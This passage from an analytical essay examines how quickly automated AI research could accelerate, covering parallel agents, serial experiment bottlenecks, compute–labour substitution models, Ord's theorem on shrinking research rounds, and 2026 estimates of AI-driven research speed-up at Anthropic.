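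*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* reports that parallel agents also slow down in long sessions. On the programming-contest problem, the four parallel agents improved their average best score by only 1.2 percent in the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent such plateaus, and in a further test, 30 more proposals from each agent brought a gain of just 1.4 percent. On another problem, a team whose harness had agents periodically clear their working memory and start afresh finished 15 percent ahead of the ordinary parallel agents. The ordinary agents' long histories had apparently kept them attached to old ideas, and adding more agents with the same history would not have fixed that.

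*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for how well a group of AI research agents performs. With N agents and t hours, the score P is

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = a × log(bN + 1) × log(ct + 1),

and a, b and c are constants. (This P is a score out of 100, unrelated to Trammell's.) If b and c are both 1, for illustration, eight agents working for 24 hours do about as well as 15 agents working for 12 hours. To get the same score in one hour takes about 27,000 agents. The formula makes short deadlines very expensive, yet it still lets enough agents reach a perfect score in any length of time. The researchers required this before fitting it to data, so it isn't evidence that enough agents could do so. Trammell's objection to the standard equation applies here too.

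Some physical research can also run in parallel if there is enough equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several agents each had their own robot and tested different ideas for controlling it. The agents copied successful methods from one another. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. Each trial still took just as long, but the group needed fewer trials in a row.

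According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This suggests that very large groups can contribute to difficult research. But without a comparison to smaller groups on the same problem, we can't tell whether 10,000 agents were much faster than 1,000 would have been. Mathematicians can also divide a proof into separate claims and check each by reasoning, whereas testing a claim about how to train a better model usually requires an experiment.

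Trammell's proposed test with increasing numbers of agents would provide that comparison for AI research. He also suggests measuring how investment in better coordination tools changes the results. Suppose that, with the same model and the same problem, adding agents stopped helping at 1,000 this year and at 4,000 next year. P would have grown fourfold in a year. If the number of AI researchers a company could run had grown tenfold in that time, parallelization technology would be falling behind, and more and more of the new researchers would have nothing useful to do.

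## What faster thinking, better judgement and more computing power can speed up

If a problem takes ten days of continuous thought, and each day's reasoning starts from the previous day's conclusion, a thousand copies of an AI researcher would still need ten days to solve it, while a single copy that thinks 30 times as fast would need eight hours.

Speed can also replace copies when the work is pure thinking. If 30 researchers can each analyse one set of results in a day, one researcher who is 30 times as fast can analyse all 30 sets in a day, one after another. But a chip usually produces more text in total when it runs many copies side by side, each more slowly, so a company that wants very fast researchers gets less total work from its chips.

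### Does new insight have to come in sequence?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, claims that it does. Liang models a task as E decisions, of which a share ν is novel, meaning that an AI system can't reliably predict what its user wants. The user has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the task. The total human effort H is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

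where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Twice the task takes twice the human effort unless all four terms are zero, so better AI lowers the effort but doesn't change how it grows with the task. Liang admits that this proportionality is mostly an assumption, because the model gives each decision a fixed cost and each task a fixed share of novel decisions. The absence of any middle ground, where effort grows more slowly than the task, follows from those assumptions.

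Liang then applies the model to AI research, with H as the effort of the AI system itself or its overseers, and concludes that "insight generation is fundamentally serial". This doesn't follow from the formula, which adds up effort regardless of order. The model also treats decisions as roughly independent, so different researchers could make them at the same time. In Liang's separate equation for teams, n people do the basic work in 1/n of the time, and only coordination overhead limits the size of the team.

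The claim about insight is therefore an additional assumption, which Liang supports by arguing that each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. That is probably true of some breakthroughs, but many records in the NanoGPT speedrun used ideas that people could have imported at the start.

Even if Liang is right, research could still finish in days. Liang points out that an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of serial insight into a few days, a gain that "comes from clock speed, not parallelism". This calculation works only if the whole year is spent thinking, and Liang's model leaves out the time that physical actions take. Liang also concedes that the share of work that is novel shrinks as AI systems learn. The model might not apply at all to a system that kept learning during a task.

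### Fast thinkers still wait for experiments

In a hypothetical 14-day round of improvement, researchers spend seven days planning, writing code and interpreting results, and seven days waiting for experiments. If AI researchers think 30 times as fast, their seven days of work take 5.6 hours, but the experiments still take a week. The round then lasts 7.2 days, which is only about 1.9 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, because the waiting doesn't get faster and so limits the overall speedup. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only another 5.6 hours. The speedup depends heavily on the share of the original round spent waiting. The same AI researchers would make a round 7.7 times as fast if waiting took up a tenth of it, and 1.1 times as fast if waiting took up nine-tenths.

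The researchers could use the waiting time to prepare a follow-up for each likely result, but that would also save at most 5.6 hours. They would gain much more by shortening the experiments, which they could do by rewriting slow code, stopping failing runs early or finding a short test that predicts the result of a long one. If this reduced the seven days of experiments to one, the round would take about 30 hours and be 11 times as fast as the original.

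The AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* estimates the overall effect by comparing two imaginary companies with a normal leading AI developer. The slow company has the same chips as the normal one but a fifth of the staff, who are less talented and work 50 times more slowly. Most people would expect it to make far less progress. The automated company has 50 times as many researchers as the normal one, all of them world-class and 50 times as fast. If the slow company would be about ten times slower than the normal one, the automated company should be at least ten times faster. The article's best guess is about 20 times, at which rate a year of progress would take about 18 days.

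The comparison may exaggerate the gain. AI companies have organised their research around their present mix of people and chips. The slow company would be held back both by having less labour and by having far more chips than its staff could use well. The automated company would be held back by having too few chips for its labour, but with so much fast labour it might soon find ways to work with fewer experiments.

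### Research taste

Anthropic divides the building of a leading model into engineering and research, where research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Skill at this is often called research taste, and it can save time that running more copies of an AI or having them think faster cannot. If one idea in ten works, each test takes three days, and researchers need the result of each test to think of the next idea, they will need ten tests on average, or 30 days. If better taste raises the success rate to one in three, they will need three tests on average, or nine days.

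When ideas don't depend on each other, researchers can test them all at once, so better judgement about which ones to test saves computing power rather than time. Better judgement can also reduce the number of rounds, if a researcher recognises early that a line of work will stop producing gains after a few small ones.

The possible gains from better research taste are large. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best researchers may be better at more than taste, so the speed-up may not come from taste alone.

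AI systems can already predict some research results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it an agent that searched earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea from after the model's training data ended. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance.

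Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), compared with 29 (64.4 percent) for the AI system. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 27 pairs (60 percent). The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement, much less than a researcher would spend before committing weeks to an idea.

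A company with a 77 percent accurate predictor could test only the predicted winner of each pair. It would run half as many experiments and miss the better idea about a quarter of the time. But that accuracy was for published ideas, which have already been through some selection. On unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI system, the accuracy was 63.6 percent. More data could help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used 11,488 pairs collected from 724 benchmark leaderboards to train much smaller models for the same task.

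Choosing between two ideas is easier than finding a good one. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how AI agents judge early-stage research, describes blind comparisons in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ideas, but this advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with human papers, also blind. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas found in none of the human papers did worst, so the models had probably found weak directions rather than opportunities that people had overlooked.

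*TasteVal* (2026) measures a different part of taste, the ability to design a series of experiments on a given problem and learn from the results. The tested model plans the experiments and a fixed coding agent carries them out, so differences in coding ability don't affect the score. A researcher who matches an expert's score using half as much computation over successive experiments counts as having twice the expert's taste, so taste multiplies the value of computing power. The benchmark has eight tasks, and models are compared with the best of at least two experts on each. Across 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, final scores relative to the expert doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. That trend doesn't account for how much computation the models used, so it doesn't show how quickly taste improved by the benchmark's own definition.

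### Chips for researchers, experiments and training

AI researchers run on chips that their company could otherwise use for experiments or for training new models. If a company has 90,000 chips divided equally among the three uses and moves 20,000 from experiments to AI researchers, it can run two-thirds more researchers but only a third as many experiments. Each researcher then gets a fifth as many experiments as before.

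*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats each of the three uses as a possible bottleneck. The best way to divide chips among them isn't known, and Tadepalli leaves that question to future research, so even the largest speed-ups in his model assume that experiments and training both have enough chips.

Better judgement about which experiments to run would let a company move chips from experiments to other uses. More efficient algorithms can let the same chips run more AI researchers, perform more experiments of a given kind and train a better model.

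### The constant-elasticity formula

How much a company can gain from extra researchers while its chips stay the same depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity formula, the same kind that Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. In Davidson's version,

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed of AI software progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α, which Davidson sets to 0.5, measures how much computing power matters. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

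With ρ = −0.2 and K fixed at 1, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2))^(−5).

Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. Even an unlimited number of researchers, however clever, would need about 11 days to make the progress that takes a year today.

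| ρ | σ | Greatest possible speed-up | Shortest time for a year of today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 6 months |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3 months |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 9 weeks |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 11 days |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 3.6 days |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 9 hours |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

Economic studies put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. But small changes in ρ greatly change the limit, and so do changes in α. With ρ still at −0.2, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the limit from 32 to about 410, and raising α to 0.7 lowers the limit to 6.

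The formula also counts only total computing power, so research could take longer than the table suggests if its experiments had to run one after another.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used more of it per employee. How strongly they responded to the change in prices reveals σ through the equation

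ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r),

where K is computing power for research, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. The result was σ = 2.58. Thinking and computing power would then be good substitutes, and fixed chips would put no upper limit on the speed of research.

Their second model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so the number a company can run depends on its research computing power divided by the computing power of its main training runs. This model gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

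A simplified example shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment that uses 1 percent as much computation as the largest run then costs ten times as much. Suppose also that wages stay the same and the company spends a growing share of its budget on computation. In the first model, the company is buying far more computation because it became cheaper, which suggests that computation can replace staff. In the second, it is spending more on experiments even though they became more expensive, which suggests that staff can't replace the computation those experiments need.

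If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible as long as the gains from extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, it is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves (β below zero in the research equation). Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

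Neither estimate is strong. The researchers didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of large experiments constant throughout their data, even though the second model is about the effect of that number. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

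The first estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of computing power. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the point where the limit on the speed-up disappears. With α at 0.5, that gives a maximum speed-up of roughly 300 times. The second model gave values of σ close to or below zero in every check.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson's research note, published four months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, already discusses the objection behind their second model. He replies that researchers may not need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and could instead learn from tests that use a shrinking fraction of the company's computing power. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck,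 software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is weaker evidence about any one company, because leading developers increased their spending and may have kept running many large experiments.

His second reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. K in the formula would then grow along with L, even without new chips. But as Chan and colleagues note, the gain cancels out in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because better algorithms improve experiments and the main training run by the same proportion. The company's largest run produces a more capable model, and experiments of the size needed to improve that model take as much computing power as before.

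A company could avoid this by keeping its largest model small. The discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggests that an automated company might aim for training runs of about 10^25 calculations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest run it could do by then. It could run many experiments close to that size, and efficiency improvements would let it run more. But its models would be less capable, and it would miss improvements that work only at a larger scale.

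Davidson also doubts that economic estimates apply to AI research. Most studies cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They also tend to cover short periods, but factories get better at using plentiful labour when they have years to reorganise. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks.

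His last argument is that progress needs only one workable route to better AI. In the formula, progress stalls when any input runs out, but researchers can switch to whichever approach needs the least computing power. If they can't run enough large experiments, they can work on harnesses, training data or better-designed small tests. The argument holds only if at least one of these approaches can yield enough progress.

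Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, the exact value matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but it matters at smaller increases if the question is whether the research could finish in days. If research labour grows a thousandfold, a year of progress takes 12 days if ρ is 0 (32 times as fast) and five weeks if ρ is −0.2 (10 times as fast). Davidson's own forecast is for a longer period than days. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, in less than a year, better software alone will achieve what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training computation.

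### Data that could settle the disagreement

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They propose that AI companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would replace the assumption that research always uses a third as much computing power as training. Companies could also record, for each improvement they adopt, the smallest experiment that correctly predicted its effect at full scale. If those experiments kept getting smaller relative to the largest training run, Davidson's first reply would be right. If they stayed at about 1 percent of that run's size, Whitfill and Wu's second model would be closer to the truth.

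Researchers can't fully separate the effects of labour and computing power using data on past spending, because both grew at the same time. Whitfill and Wu therefore plan randomised trials. A company could give some teams ten times as many AI researchers, others ten times as many chips for experiments, and others both. If extra researchers helped only the teams that also had extra chips, labour and computing power would be strong complements.

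The company could test thinking speed in the same way by running the same AI researchers at normal speed and at ten times that speed, with the same chips for experiments. If the faster group finished in half the time, Amdahl's law would imply that waiting took up about 44 percent of the normal-speed group's schedule. The company could then give both groups more chips to find out how much of that waiting came from queues and how much from experiments that take a long time to run.

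## How the lengths of successive rounds add up

If every dependent round takes the same time, the total is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of one. But AI systems may shorten the rounds as they improve, and then one has to add up the separate lengths. If T₁ is the generation time of the first round, T₂ that of the second and so on, N dependent rounds take

T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N.

This total can stay small even when N is very large, provided the first rounds are short and later ones shrink quickly enough.

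### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Ord illustrates this with an example based on the work of the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed has doubled many times because people kept finding ways to improve computers. Suppose AI systems take over that research and need two years for the first doubling. They then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they need only one year for the second doubling, six months for the third, and so on. The total is

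2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Each round takes half of the time remaining before the end of the fourth year. An infinite number of rounds would therefore fit into four years, and by then computers would be infinitely fast. But the first two rounds take three of the four years, and after nine rounds all the later ones would have to fit into less than three days. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes, in which the AI systems would have to design, manufacture and install faster chips.

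Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a continuous model that also takes spending into account. In it, c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI systems together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The two equations are

dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = a × c,

where R is the rate of spending on AI. More spending and cheaper computing enlarge the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff set a so that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed the same size. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys AI systems equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years.

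Solomonoff predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. He didn't expect anything to become infinite, and wrote that such results usually show where equations stop being valid. In his equations, most of the hundredfold growth comes late. The community takes more than five years to double, and it passes a hundred times its original size about six weeks before its size becomes infinite.

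### When continuous growth becomes infinite

Many models reduce the feedback loop to a single equation,

dA/dt = k × A^p,

where A is the quality of AI software, k sets the overall speed, and p measures how strongly the present level speeds up further progress. If p is 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last by a factor of 2^(p−1).

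At p = 2 that factor is 2, so a first doubling of two years gives the series in Ord's example, and growth reaches infinity after four years. At p = 1.1, each doubling is only 7 percent shorter than the one before, so with the same first doubling, growth takes about 30 years to reach infinity. Doublings that shrink by a constant percentage always have a finite total length, so any p above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time.

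The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out how long A takes to become infinite when A and k both start at 1. It takes 1 unit of time with an exponent of 2, 10 units with 1.1, and 100 units with 1.01. He also found that A can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. If A grows at a rate of A × (1 + ln A), it follows an exponential of an exponential. If the logarithm is squared, A again becomes infinite in a finite time.

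An exponent of 2 can arise when two ordinary effects combine. In an earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec first assumed that every discovery multiplies computer speed, but he called this "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then made a weaker assumption, that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows with the square of knowledge, and if computers produce the new knowledge, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. With only one of the two effects, growth is exponential.

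Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews many such models and notes that few people, if any, consider infinite progress plausible. He argues that a model with an infinity can still be useful, because it may fit well until some factor it leaves out becomes important. For example, Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, but it predicts the motion of planets well.

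### The exponent p and the returns to research effort

The exponent p is easy to confuse with r, the returns to research effort, partly because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent. Both come from the standard research equation, dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β). Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, the amount of research labour L is C × A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

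dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

so p = 1 + λ − β. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses r = λ/β. If research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort.

Both numbers pass 1 at the point where λ equals β, so either can show whether progress accelerates. Otherwise they differ, as in these invented cases where the first doubling of A takes 180 days:

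| λ | β | r | p | Change in length with each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 6.9 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | None | 4.9 years | Never |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years | 3.8 years |

The last two cases have the same r, but one reaches infinity in about half the time of the other. An estimate of r above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate, but not how quickly. None of the four cases produces ten doublings within days, because the first doubling alone takes 180 days.

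The model also leaves out experiments, so Epoch AI warns that it may make an explosion look more likely than it is.

### Ord's theorem about separate rounds

A continuous equation has no rounds, so even the smallest increase in A immediately speeds up the next one. In actual AI research, an improvement can't speed up further work until developers finish it and put it to use. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. A continuous model is accurate enough for such short steps, but the steps in AI research can last months.

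The difference between continuous growth and growth in separate rounds can be very large. Suppose A starts at 1, each round takes 90 days, and each round adds A² to A. If A grows continuously at the equivalent rate, it reaches infinity on day 90. With separate rounds, A is only 2 on day 90, then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806 over the next three rounds. It passes 10 trillion at the end of the sixth round, on day 540. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds have ended by then and each has added a finite amount.

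Rounds can also change in length. For this case, Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains in A add up without limit, so that A eventually exceeds every finite level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains leaves A finite. If A has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that limit. Together, the two conditions are enough. All the rounds then end by some finite date, and since A exceeds any given level after enough rounds, it has exceeded every level by that date.

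Rounds can keep getting shorter forever and still fail the first condition. If round n takes 90/n days, so that the first takes 90 days, the second 45 and the third 30, then a thousand rounds take 674 days and a million take 1,295. With enough rounds, the total exceeds any number of days. The second condition is easier to meet because the gains don't have to grow, so adding 1 to A in every round is enough.

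Growth can't become infinite in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length. For example, if every round takes at least an hour, at most 8,760 rounds fit into a year, so A stays finite over that year however much each round adds. Ord expects rounds to have a minimum length, but his theorem holds for any minimum above zero, even a microsecond, so it doesn't by itself rule out a takeoff in days.

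Ord warns against using doubling times in place of generation times. If three successive 90-day rounds multiply A by 2, 4 and 16, the average doubling time within each round falls from 90 days to 45 and then to 22.5. Somebody who looked only at doubling times might expect A to reach infinity soon, although each round still takes 90 days.

Burtsev (2026) finds a similar limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a continuous model with a delay. He defines a "reproduction number", which compares how much a small improvement in AI helps later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of the improvement grows over successive development cycles. More research capacity can speed up this growth, but the effect can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a 90-day cycle, the effect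 takes at least 90 days to double. A company could bring the doubling time down to a week by shortening the cycle to a week, but not by adding researchers to the same 90-day cycle.

### Phases of an explosion with a floor

If rounds have a minimum length and each one multiplies A by the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed. As AI systems take over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, A approaches an upper limit and levels off.

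If each round instead adds a fixed amount to A, growth at the floor is only linear. Ord considers the exponential version quite plausible, but he derives the phases from assumptions rather than data.

The upper limit could come from what neural networks can do on the available chips, or from training data that leave out important skills. Ord notes that an explosion could stop well short of the highest possible intelligence. If it stopped below the best human experts in some fields, even very short rounds wouldn't finish the process, as defined here, until someone found a way past the limit.

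### Adding up twenty rounds

Suppose the first round takes 90 days, each later round is 30 percent shorter than the one before, and no round can take less than 7 days. The first eight rounds take 90, 63, 44, 31, 22, 15, 11 and 7.4 days, or about 283 days in total. The ninth would take 5.2 days without the 7-day minimum, so it and every later round take 7 days. Twenty rounds therefore take about 283 + 12 × 7 = 367 days.

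The floor matters surprisingly little in this case. Without it, twenty rounds would still take 300 days, because the first three alone take 197.

The 7-day floor would matter more if the count started later. If AI systems became able to replace every remote research worker after the eighth round, the twelve remaining rounds would take 84 days with that floor, about 21 days with a one-day floor, and about 17 days with no floor.

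For all twenty rounds to finish in a week, the average round would have to take 8.4 hours. If each round were 30 percent shorter than the one before, with no minimum length, the first would have to take about two days. If the first round takes 90 days, the whole process can't finish within days however fast the later rounds are, unless AI systems can do without that round or it ends before the count of days starts.

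A process with far fewer rounds can also take longer than days:

| Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|
| 20, starting at 90 days and shrinking by 30%, with a 7-day floor | 367 days |
| The same 20 with a 1-day floor | 304 days |
| The same 20 with no floor | 300 days |
| 3 of 30 days each | 90 days |
| 500 of 8.4 hours each | 175 days |
| 20 of 8.4 hours each | 7 days |

Either many dependent rounds or a few long ones would rule out a takeoff in days. Three rounds of 30 days would be enough even if AI systems skipped almost every layer of work, and even one would be enough if it had to happen after the count started. Five hundred short rounds would also be enough.

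### Large gains in a few rounds

AI systems don't need infinite growth to surpass human experts. Two examples from Ord show how little the difference between finite and infinite growth can matter in practice. Suppose that in both, A starts at 1 and the first round takes 90 days.

In one example, A starts at 1, and the nth round takes 90/n days and multiplies A by 2^A. The round lengths have no finite total, so A never becomes infinite, but after four rounds, on about day 188, it is a number with 620 digits. In the other example, A also starts at 1, but the nth round takes 90/n^1.01 days and adds only 1/n to A. These round lengths have a finite total, so A becomes infinite after about 25 years, but after four rounds it has only just passed 3. The first example is much more worrying for anyone concerned about sudden change, even though A becomes infinite only in the second.

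Ord considers an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never become infinite, but after a year it would be about 310 times its starting value. Ord points out that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, because research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress each year.

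Infinite growth also doesn't guarantee that AI has surpassed people. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's errors. If the system stops making errors on one kind of task, this average becomes infinite, even though the system's success rate has only risen to 100 percent. The system might still be worse than people at other tasks.

For the time needed to finish, the gain per round matters as much as the floor. If each round takes time s and multiplies A by g, an increase by a factor of G takes about

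s × ln G / ln g.

Halving the length of each round halves the total time. Squaring the gain per round, for example from twofold to fourfold, does the same. Nobody knows how large an increase in software quality AI would need to outperform the best experts in nearly every field, so the table uses a thousandfold increase as an illustration:

| Gain per round | Rounds needed | 90-day first round, shrinking to 7 days | Every round 7 days | Every round 1 day |
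|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 | 444 days | 217 days | 31 days |
| Twofold | 10 | 297 days | 70 days | 10 days |
| Tenfold | 3 | 197 days | 21 days | 3 days |

If a round can be as short as one day, software could become a thousand times as good in a week, provided each of seven rounds made it about 2.7 times as good. A single round would have to produce the whole increase if rounds took at least seven days.

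## How fast the loop runs now, and how long forecasters expect it to take

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had at least a year earlier, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Fitting a year of research into three days would require a 122-fold speed-up. Nobody has measured how quickly companies could go from a twofold speed-up to a 122-fold one, so forecasts of the whole process depend heavily on assumptions about its later stages.

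### Measurements up to September 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document that accompanies a new model) that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Two months later, it reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how both statements could be true. He stresses that the assumptions are his own and that some colleagues disagree.

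Kwa first estimates how much more each researcher gets done. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding and now produce M times as much code, a standard economic model gives a total gain of

U = M^β.

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, each researcher is √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps only with code. This result depends little on how well extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time to other tasks, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become far more than eight times as fast, which would also leave them much more time for everything else. Kwa's estimate therefore stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions.

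The larger uncertainty is whether the new code is as useful as the old. In an early-2025 trial by METR, programmers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI (the central estimate). If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and a version of the model that separates important from unimportant code gives a gain of roughly two. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5.

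More productive researchers don't speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is roughly

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. The rule behind these figures has no term for waiting, so we can't use it to estimate when training runs or experiments would stop further gains.

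*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham that METR published in July 2026, models whether AI progress could speed up research enough to keep acceleration going by itself. Suppose an improvement worth one month of progress speeds up research enough to produce another 0.4 months, which in turn produces 0.16, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 months. If each gain produced another at least as large, they would never fade.

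The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to set off an explosion. In the example above, a loop that weak would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0.4, and a month's improvement would grow to between 1.1 and 1.25 months. Naam doesn't estimate how long an explosion would last if the loop crossed that threshold, and his argument includes neither a serial floor nor a cap on parallel work.

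Anthropic's own estimates rose during these months. In August it stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

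In September, Anthropic still did not find a sustained doubling. It estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

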